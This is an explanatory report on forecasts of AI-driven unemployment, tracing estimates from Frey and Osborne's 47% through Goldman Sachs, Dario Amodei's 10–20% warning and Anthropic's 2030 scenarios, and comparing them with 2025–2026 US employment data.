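# Forecasts of AI-driven unemployment from lab leaders, economists and Metaculus

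## Estimates of jobs at risk before May 2025

Economists, banks and international organizations have published estimates of the jobs at risk from AI since the early 2010s. The best known is that 47% of US jobs were at high risk. These estimates measure different things, and few of them forecast unemployment, meaning how many people will lose work or never find it because of AI. The subject reached a much wider public in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

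### The basic terms

The labor force is everyone who is working or looking for work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job, and the participation rate is the share of adults in the labor force. Someone who stops looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed and lowers the participation rate. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement is the loss of a job because AI does the work, even if the worker finds another. Automation means that AI does a task in place of a worker, and augmentation means that AI helps the worker do it.

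In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 people have jobs and 25 are looking for one. The labor force is 625, the unemployment rate is 4.0% and the participation rate is 62.5%. Twenty of the employed are bookkeepers, and a new AI product can do half of their tasks, so all twenty jobs are exposed. If lower prices bring in enough new clients, all twenty bookkeepers keep their jobs. If instead ten lose their jobs, six of them find other work in the town and four retire early or go back to school, AI has displaced ten people. But 25 people are still looking for work in a labor force of 621, so the unemployment rate stays at 4.0% while the participation rate falls to 62.1%.

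Unemployment figures can miss slower hiring in the same way. Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory point out in *Labor market impacts* that many young people entering the market have no previous occupation on record, and that those who don't find work may leave the labor force.

### Earlier forecasts and their record

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment", called it a temporary phase of adjustment, and expected a 15-hour working week within a century. Computers and factory automation revived the worry in the 1950s and 1960s, leading to congressional hearings and a multivolume report from a presidential commission. Michael Handel recounts in a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) that concern faded in the late 1960s as growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5%. In the decades that followed, jobs disappeared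 and new kinds of work replaced them, though not always for the same people. MIT News' *Most work is new work, US census data shows* describes how new jobs since 1980 have clustered in specialized professional work and low-paid services.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares new work with job losses across 306 US occupations between 1990 and 2018, and the result depends on how losses are measured. Job titles that the census added in that period made up the equivalent of about 32 million full-time jobs by 2018, a fifth of the total. Occupations that shrank lost 11 million jobs, so the ratio of new work to losses was almost three to one. If each occupation is instead compared with what it would have employed had it grown in step with the economy, the shortfall is 29.6 million and the ratio falls to 1.09. Neither measure isolates jobs lost to automation.

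Official job forecasts have been more accurate than alarmist ones, mostly because they predicted little change. *How predictable is job destruction?* (Massenkoff, October 2025) compares forecasts from the government's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, made from the 1940s to the 1990s, with what happened. Employment grew by 57% over two decades in the third of occupations with the best outlook and by 12% in the third with the worst, according to *Which jobs are future-proofed* (2026), an episode of the radio show The Indicator from Planet Money about the research. Much of that accuracy came from existing trends, and the handbook's forecasts were only slightly better than simply extending those trends. The handbook also missed at least one collapse caused by technology, predicting in the 1940s that telegraph operator jobs would decline too gradually to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs.

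The Bureau of Labor Statistics' evaluations of its own projections support the same conclusion. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the agency correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups, though direction is easy to predict when most occupations grow. For 2008–18, the agency projected average growth of 10.1%, but actual growth was 6.7%, and it was right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 52% of the time. This record supports forecasting slow change, but it comes from decades when change was slow, so it offers little help in predicting a break from that pattern.

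### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The modern debate starts with *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They asked how much of US employment it was technically feasible for computers to take over.

They began with a model of production in which output is

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β

Here L_S is labor on tasks that computers can do, C is computer capital, L_NS is labor on tasks that computers cannot do, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of L_NS in output. Because C is added to L_S, computers replace that labor one for one. As computing gets cheaper, workers move to tasks that computers cannot do, and nobody in the model becomes unemployed.

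In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne judged that occupations relying heavily on perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence were unlikely to be computerised over the next decade or two. A workshop of Oxford engineers helped them settle on these three "engineering bottlenecks". Perception and manipulation includes handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered home, and social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care.

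The 47% then took four steps:

1. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if they thought it automatable and 0 if not.
2. They described every occupation by nine ratings that stood for the bottlenecks, among them finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings came from O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves.
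3. A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, worked out how the ratings went with the labels. It then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They called a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk" and added up employment in those occupations. The sum was 47% of US jobs.

Frey and Osborne also tested the classifier over 100 random splits of the 70 labeled occupations. According to Osborne's lecture slides, it learned from half of them each time and tried to predict the labels of the rest. It did well, but the test measured only whether the classifier agreed with the people who had done the labeling, not whether those people were right about the technology. The 47% figure also depends on the cut-off. Tire repairers, at 0.70, count in full toward it, while an occupation at 0.69 would not count at all. Frey and Osborne wrote in the paper that they made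 no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

### The 9% reply and what happened next

In a 2016 working paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Many workers in "high-risk" occupations spend part of the week dealing with customers or solving problems with colleagues. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, they estimated the risk job by job and put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9%. A 2017 follow-up attributed the gap to this variation in tasks. With the same data, the US figure was 38% if everyone in an occupation was assumed to have the same tasks and 9% if tasks could vary between workers. A 2018 OECD study of 32 countries put the share of jobs at high risk at 14%.

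In 2018, Frey and Osborne objected to the 9% estimate. They argued that its model also used workers' personal characteristics, such as age and education, which have no bearing on whether a machine can do the job. They agreed that many readers had misread the 47% figure, and repeated that it measured what was technically possible. In a 2024 reappraisal, they wrote that generative AI had extended the scope of automation to some creative and social work, especially remote work, but that face-to-face contact kept its value.

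ITIF, a Washington think tank, noted in *Oops The Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) that US productivity growth had been weak since 2013. The point is fair because replacing workers with machines on a large scale ought to raise output per worker. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, compared the 47% estimate and the official projections with employment data for 2010–2023 and found that the data strongly favored the official projections of gradual change. Handel's earlier article had shown how examples can exaggerate the risk. Some estimates counted three million drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy or tractor-trailer trucks, and not all of those drove long-haul.

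The ranking of occupations by risk proved more accurate than the estimate of total jobs at risk. An OECD working paper, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021), covered 21 countries and found that employment grew 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. In the United States, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) followed 70 of the original 702 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and both did worse than the low-risk group. It fell 51% among telemarketers (rated 0.99) and 47% among switchboard operators, but rose 28% among industrial truck and tractor operators (rated 0.93).

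Moderate-risk occupations fared worse on average than high-risk ones, but the average gives every occupation equal weight, and the high-risk group includes models, a tiny occupation whose employment rose by 131%. Without models, the high-risk average would also be about −6%. The sample is also narrow, because Broady and colleagues included only occupations at the two extremes of a newer AI measure. Still, some of the 2013 ratings did identify occupations that lost jobs, although nothing close to 47% of employment disappeared.

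### What the later headline numbers count

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers turned from robots and machine learning in general to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Most of the figures that politicians and journalists quote come from six series of estimates by OpenAI, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the McKinsey Global Institute, the World Economic Forum (WEF) and Goldman Sachs.

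| Series, latest edition | Headline | What it counts | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "GPTs are GPTs" (2023; journal version 2024) | 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed; 19% have at least half | Tasks an LLM could make twice as fast | Exposure |
| IMF (2024; repeated in 2026) | 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | Jobs in occupations that overlap strongly with AI's abilities | Exposure |
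| ILO (2025) | 25% of jobs worldwide; 3.3% in the top band | Jobs in occupations with tasks generative AI could do | Exposure |
| McKinsey (November 2025) | 57% of US work hours | Hours that existing AI and robots could technically automate | Exposure, in hours |
| WEF, Future of Jobs (January 2025) | 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030 | What employers expect, from all causes | Employer survey |
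| Goldman Sachs (2025 and 2026) | 6–7% of US workers | Workers who lose their jobs if adoption is wide | Predicted displacement |

"GPTs are GPTs", by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, matters most for research because many later studies reuse its scores. People and GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's newest model, rated each task in the O*NET database. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The score does not distinguish between replacing a worker and helping one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies it as a measure of theoretical exposure, separately from measures such as Anthropic's "observed exposure", which draws on how people use AI.

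Counting tasks can also misstate how much of a job is exposed. By the OpenAI method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, mainly treatment plans, records and referrals. But Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, 2026) estimate that those tasks take up 16% of working time. Weighting by time changes 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and shifts the top of the list from clerical toward analytical work.

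The scores are also old, and rerunning the same test has not been enough to update them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with three newer models as raters, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. This is a serious weakness because many studies treat the scores as fixed.

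Exposure of this kind has also not predicted job losses well so far. Broady and colleagues found that employment grew by 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where Microsoft's Copilot assistant proved most useful, and fell by about 1% in those where it was least useful. The pandemic hit manual work hardest, which explains part of the difference. The economist Levanon tested two widely used exposure rankings against federal data for 2025 and found that one had a modest positive correlation with job growth (+0.28). Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, but much professional work that the rankings scored as equally exposed grew faster.

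The IMF's estimate that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI depends partly on its cut-off. Its economists rated occupations by how far the abilities they require overlap with AI's, and called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median occupation. This relative cut-off produces a large exposed share regardless of what AI can do. The economists then considered whether society would want a person to stay in charge, as with judges and surgeons, or would let AI take over, as with telemarketers. About half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies fell into the second group.

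Editions of the same series are not always comparable. In 2023 ILO researchers had GPT-4 score tasks, and classed 2.3% of world employment as open to automation and 13% as open to augmentation. For the 2025 edition they added judgments from workers and experts and sorted occupations into bands, so its 25% covers a broader category and does not measure growth since 2023. McKinsey's figures have changed even more. Frey and Osborne cited its 2013 estimate that algorithms could substitute for some 140 million knowledge workers worldwide. In July 2023 its researchers projected, in a scenario about adoption, that automation could take over up to 30% of US work hours by 2030, with 12 million workers having to change occupation. The 57% of November 2025 is higher partly because it leaves out adoption and measures only what existing technology could do, with software agents accounting for 44 points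 and robots for 13.

The WEF's number is the least specific to AI. For its 2025 report, the WEF asked more than 1,000 employers, with 14 million workers in 55 economies, which roles they expected to grow or shrink, then scaled the answers up to the formal workforce. The 92 million lost jobs therefore include the effects of aging populations, trade conflict and the energy transition. The report attributes only 9 million of them to AI and information processing, which it also expects to create 11 million jobs. Employers' expectations also vary widely between editions. The 2020 report projected a net gain of 12 million jobs over five years, the 2023 report a net loss of 14 million, and the 2025 report a net gain of 78 million.

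### Goldman Sachs's step from exposure to unemployment

Goldman Sachs went further than the rest by giving a figure for the unemployment rate. In March 2023 its economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that two-thirds of US jobs had some exposure to AI and that AI could do about a quarter of all US work. Extending this estimate worldwide gave the widely cited figure of 300 million full-time-equivalent jobs, which counts ten jobs in which AI could do a tenth of the work as one.

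To estimate displacement from exposure, they assumed that AI would replace workers where it could do at least half of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, and assist them where it could do between a tenth and a half. Under that assumption, AI would replace 7% of US workers, assist 63% and have little effect on the other 30%. No employment data supports the threshold of one half, and the estimate is sensitive to such choices. In August 2025 the bank's economists gave a baseline displacement estimate of 6–7%, with a range from 3% to 14%.

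The bank's economists based the last step, to unemployment, on history. They found that when technology raises productivity by one percentage point, unemployment rises by about 0.3 points in the short run, and that the effect disappears within two years as people find other work. They expect AI to raise US productivity by about 15% once companies have fully adopted it. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 1.5 points a year, which implies just under half a point of extra unemployment (1.5 × 0.3), in line with the half point they published. In early 2026 they put the peak increase at about 0.6 points, again assuming a ten-year transition.

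Displacing 6–7% of workers over a decade can add only half a percentage point to unemployment because the unemployment rate counts only people out of work at one time. If AI displaces 6.5% of workers evenly over ten years, 0.65% lose their jobs each year. If each takes nine months to find a new job, about 0.5% of the workforce is searching at any time. If the same displacement happened over two years, that share would be about 2.4%, assuming people still found work in nine months. They would probably take longer, because five times as many people would be looking at once.

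## Amodei's warning, the replies and Anthropic's own scenarios

### What Amodei predicted in May 2025

On May 28, 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column published an interview in which Dario Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. His warning implied a rise in unemployment of 6 to 16 percentage points, while Goldman Sachs's economists expected AI to add about half a point. The interview included no probability or calculation for Amodei's figures. He also described an outcome he thought very possible, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs".

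The column also described how this might happen. Companies would first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace staff with agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own. At the time, people mostly used Anthropic's models for help with their work, but Amodei expected use to shift toward automation within a couple of years or less.

The US labor force is about 170 million people, so about 7 million are out of work at 4% unemployment. The number would be 17 million at 10% and 34 million at 20%, which are increases of about 10 million and 27 million from the 4% level.

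Halving entry-level office jobs could raise unemployment to 10%, the lower figure in the forecast, only if almost nobody affected found other work. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) make up about 62% of US employment, or roughly 100 million jobs. No official statistic counts how many of them are entry-level. If one in five is, losing half would put 10 million people out of work, enough to raise unemployment to 10% if they all kept looking and none found a job. Reaching 20% in the same way would take 54 million entry-level jobs, more than half of all cognitive jobs. The upper figure therefore also requires heavy losses among experienced workers, or a recession that spreads to other industries.

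### How the forecast changed

Amodei has repeated the claim about entry-level jobs several times, and old versions of it tend to resurface as news. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Amodei made the claim at Davos in January 2026 and again a few days later in the essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", published on January 26. The fair deadline is still May 2030, although counting one to five years from the essay would move it to January 2031.

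Amodei changed the wording in the essay, predicting that AI would "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). This is a weaker claim than saying AI will wipe jobs out, because a disrupted job may survive in another form. But he also warned in the essay of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

Amodei thought AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years, but he allowed up to five years for the effect on jobs because many companies adopt technology slowly. An earlier forecast of his illustrates this delay. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within months. According to Kahn, this was largely true at Anthropic by January 2026, but the share was about 20–40% at most other businesses.

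On May 5, 2026, Amodei sounded more optimistic. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". He cited the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law in support. The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines raised total coal use because they made coal cheaper to use. Amdahl's law, from computer science, holds that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. Applied to work, it means that the part of a job AI can't do limits output and keeps people employed.

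Whether the remaining 10% saves jobs depends on demand. A worker who does only that tenth can produce ten times as much, so employment in the occupation holds steady only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy four times as much, employers need four workers for every ten they had before. Amodei's remark was hardly a retraction, since he immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

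In June 2026, in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and enduring job loss despite all efforts to prevent it. Enduring job loss would be worse than a few years of high unemployment, but this warning has no number or date, so employment data can't confirm or refute it. The May 2025 version is still the one to use for checking Amodei's forecasting. Amodei proposed wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and a basic income if demand for labor falls permanently. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also summarizes the company's accompanying proposals, which cover unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and "unprecedented" levels.

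### What other executives predicted

Few other executives have given both a number and a date.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Prediction | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Prosperity that people today can't imagine | Sells AI models |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025 | AI that codes like a mid-level engineer, probably in 2025, and eventually less need for human coders | Builds AI models and employs many engineers |
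| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | June 2025 | Every job will change, and more productive companies will hire more people | Sells the chips that AI runs on |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | June 2025 | A smaller corporate workforce at Amazon within a few years | Sells AI computing and has invested in Anthropic |
| Jim Farley, Ford | June 2025 | AI will replace half of US white-collar workers, with no date given | Could cut its own office costs |
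| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most white-collar work in 12–18 months | Sells AI office software |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase | May 2026 | The economy will create new jobs, as it has before | Uses AI in banking and spoke at an Anthropic event |

Suleyman's forecast has the earliest deadline, August 2027. Fast Company's *Stop calling it inevitable* treats it as part of a wider shift among AI executives from reassurance to warning. The forecast is about the work AI will do, so it could come true without a matching rise in unemployment if office workers moved to other tasks.

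At a conference in Paris two weeks after the Axios interview, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. In July 2025 he added that productivity gains would lead to job losses if the world ran out of ideas. Dimon similarly argued that agriculture, electricity and the internet all changed work and that people found new jobs, though not always in the towns that had lost factories.

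All of these speakers have something to gain. An alarming forecast advertises how capable a company's AI is, and a reassuring one makes AI easier to sell to employers and harder to regulate. Kahn considers the January essay partly marketing but doesn't doubt that Amodei is sincere. Lichtenberg says the milder tone of May 2026 could reflect new evidence or the political damage from talking about a bloodbath. Amodei has also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI revenue, which would cost Anthropic money. Commercial interest can explain both the warnings and the reassurances, so it is weak evidence about which are right.

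### Why many economists expect less

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper services to bring in more customers. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal advice gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the profession may grow. This takes time, however, and the gains may not go to those who lose work. Partners at a law firm could prosper while first-year associates lose document review.

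Technology also creates new tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that in the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones. History therefore gives less reason than it did a generation ago to expect new work to replace what is automated. In *LAIbor Economics*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Autor (2026) leaves open how many new tasks AI will create, how quickly, and what skills they will require. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, focus more on the value of expertise. AI could make many people's skills worth less, or let more people do valuable work in fields such as health care and law, and they expect some of both. If they are right, much of the damage could show up in pay rather than in the unemployment rate.

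In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people could still have well-paid work even if AI were better than them at everything. Computing power would be limited, so companies would use it where it earned the most and leave other work to people. Smith presents this outcome as possible, not certain.

Amodei largely accepts one of the objections, that adoption will be slow. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives it more weight than Amodei does. He told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, that the technology will get very good but enter the economy more slowly than people think.

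The most specific reply came from Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, who predicted in July 2026 that AI would cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen*, his main reason was that AI's abilities are uneven. The government's O*NET database contains no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. People who know more about a subject also get better results from Claude, which suggests that AI adds to their skills. McCrory also found no relative rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

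McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could be right. McCrory also conceded that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei accepts much of the history. In passages Lockwood quotes from the January essay, he recalls that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that workers moved to industry and then to office jobs as farming needed fewer of them. In the essay, he also rejects the idea of a fixed "lump of labor". He argues that AI is faster and broader than the technologies behind that history.

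One argument about speed is that people and labor markets react slowly, so the transition could be unusually painful even if employment eventually recovers. Slow adoption by companies offers workers limited protection. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes Amodei's view that startups with few employees will replace established firms that hesitate.

Amodei sees AI as a more general substitute for human thinking than any earlier machine. A junior analyst who loses a job in finance can't easily move to consulting or law if AI is taking the entry-level work there too. AI's weaknesses tend to disappear within months, so if AI does 90% of a job, the 10% left to people may keep shrinking. In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei concludes that rising demand and comparative advantage "may be overwhelmed by the pace of the technology".

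The breadth argument is strong for office work but has little bearing on nurses and electricians. The speed argument depends on how quickly ordinary companies adopt AI, which Amodei misjudged in his forecast about code.

### How Anthropic's economists model unemployment

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil attributes the gap between forecasts to disagreement over AI's progress, its adoption, how well it can substitute for workers, and how well firms and workers adapt. Korinek, Jones and colleagues put numbers on each of these in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026 and McCrory co-wrote. The paper's three scenarios for 2030 are detailed hypotheticals with no probabilities attached.

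The model divides workers into cognitive occupations, which AI affects, and all others, which it does not. The work that AI takes from people is

tasks AI can do × share of that work done with AI × share of AI use that automates

In the extreme scenario, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 27% of all tasks in the economy. In the two milder scenarios, new tasks for people offset part of the loss.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
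|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do, as a share of all tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Work taken from people | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
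| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI does 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Data on how people use Claude suggests that AI can do 14% of tasks, and companies use it for about a tenth of that work. By 2030, the share of all work done by AI reaches 4% in the modest scenario, roughly a threefold rise, and 30% in the extreme one, a rise of more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

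If AI takes over 27% of tasks, fewer than 27% of workers lose their jobs, because a richer economy needs more of the remaining work. Before AI, cognitive tasks make up about 62% of human work and other tasks 38%. Removing 27 points of cognitive work leaves 35 points of it and 38 of other work. If workers are spread in proportion to the remaining work, cognitive jobs fall to about 48% of employment (35 ÷ 73), so about 14% of all workers have to leave cognitive work. NPR reports that in the extreme scenario, fewer than half of those who lose their jobs find new ones.

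Unemployment in 2030 depends on wages and on how quickly people find new jobs. When demand for cognitive workers falls, their wages would have to fall for everyone to stay employed. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages move halfway to that lower level each year, and that employers lay off workers in the meantime. Laid-off workers then struggle to change fields, since a software engineer, for example, can't quickly become a nurse. In normal times, by the model's estimate, looking for work in the other group of occupations is only 17% as effective as looking in one's own. The extreme scenario assumes 4%, a figure no one can yet measure because AI has not displaced enough people.

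In the extreme scenario, unemployment depends heavily on how flexible wages are, even when AI's abilities and adoption are the same. With fully flexible wages, unemployment is 3.1%, lower than without AI, but cognitive wages are 42% below their level without AI. With very rigid wages, unemployment is 15.2% and cognitive wages are about 3% higher than without AI. Two forecasters could therefore agree about AI and still disagree about unemployment, and unemployment could be low even if AI greatly reduced pay.

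Unemployment reaches Amodei's range of 10–20% only in the extreme scenario, and even there it stays below 20% when wages are very rigid. Judging by the model, halving entry-level jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment to 10%. If a fifth of cognitive jobs are entry-level, halving them removes 10% of cognitive jobs, less than half the loss that comes with 11.9% unemployment in the extreme scenario.

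At the low end, Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total productivity by less than 0.7% over ten years, because using it would be profitable for only about 5% of tasks. Even the modest scenario has a slightly larger GDP gain than Acemoglu's estimate implies.

Some of the model's omissions probably make its unemployment figures too low. It leaves out the further layoffs that follow when laid-off workers cut their spending, and the advances in robotics that could eliminate physical jobs. Other omissions probably make the figures too high, because the model does not include displaced workers leaving the labor force or governments stepping in to help.

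Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections that remain unresolved. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed. Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities and adoption are growing. Unemployment data may take longer to show which scenario is closest, since almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

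## What US employment data showed in 2025 and 2026

### The unemployment rate

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.2% in June. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published a rate of 4.6% for November 2025, according to Calculated Risk's *November Employment Report* (2025).

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and that unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. These departures are too few to explain why unemployment is so far below the level Amodei predicted. About 6.8 million people were unemployed in November, and adding another million to both the unemployed and the labor force gives a rate of about 4.6%, less than half of the 10% at the bottom of his range.

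AI is only one possible reason the labor force shrank. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker points to near-zero net immigration, which means the recent average job growth of 47,000 a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Part of the change may also be statistical, because the government updates its population estimates every January.

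Office work had not slumped, judging by the October figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Professional and business services, which include law, consulting and much computer work, had added 269,000 jobs since a low in October 2025. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over was 2.6%. But the information industry, which includes software publishing and media, lost about 33,000 jobs in the three months to October.

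### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns early-career workers. It comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025 and uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by their "GPTs are GPTs" exposure scores and compare employment by age.

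Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with an average of 6%.

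In the simple comparison above, the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months, from 15% with data to July 2025 to 19%. The study's earlier headline figures, a relative decline of 13% in the first version and 16% in a later one, are not comparable with the 19%. They came from a regression that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that a firm's general troubles would not look like an effect of AI. The within-firm estimates still show a relative decline, but they became more sensitive to the choice of method after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data. That weakens one of the study's main defenses against another explanation, that exposed young people might be more likely to work at firms that were struggling for other reasons.

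Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. This resembles the start of the sequence Axios described in May 2025, in which companies stop creating jobs before they replace anyone.

The pattern holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work, but it weakens when they account for education. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by 9 points once they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment is appropriate if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt educated young workers, but it hides part of AI's effect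 if a degree mostly marks the kind of textbook knowledge that AI can reproduce. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. For 2022 to 2024, ADP's payroll records show a gap of 13 points between the most and least exposed occupations, while the Census Bureau's American Community Survey shows 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, and recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of it. The Stanford result is therefore more convincing for office industries than for the economy as a whole.

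### Do firms that use AI hire fewer young people?

If AI caused the decline in young workers' employment, the decline should be largest at the firms that use AI most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't test this directly because firms are anonymous in ADP's records, so they compared states instead. They found that employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs fell most sharply in the states where people use Claude most.

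Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and jobs. They found the same drop in early-career employment as in the United States. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers more than other workplaces did, even when they also paid for the tools and trained staff. For workers who used chatbots, the estimates rule out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2%.

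This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that a firm adopts chatbots and then hires fewer juniors, but weaker evidence against effects that reach every firm. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to support it, so Humlum and Vestergaard were comparing more use with less use rather than with none. A firm that has not adopted AI might also stop hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that has. The employment records also end in December 2024, and the technology has improved quickly since then.

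Evidence from individual US firms points the other way. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of firms that advertised jobs for generative AI specialists. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms from 2023. But firms that advertise such jobs are unusual, and some may have been cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic.

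### When the decline began

Frank and colleagues question the timing. They use monthly unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that someone in a given occupation and state is claiming benefits. In AI-exposed occupations, that risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and leveled off afterward. It also closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they account for interest rates, AI exposure explains almost nothing more about the risk after ChatGPT's launch.

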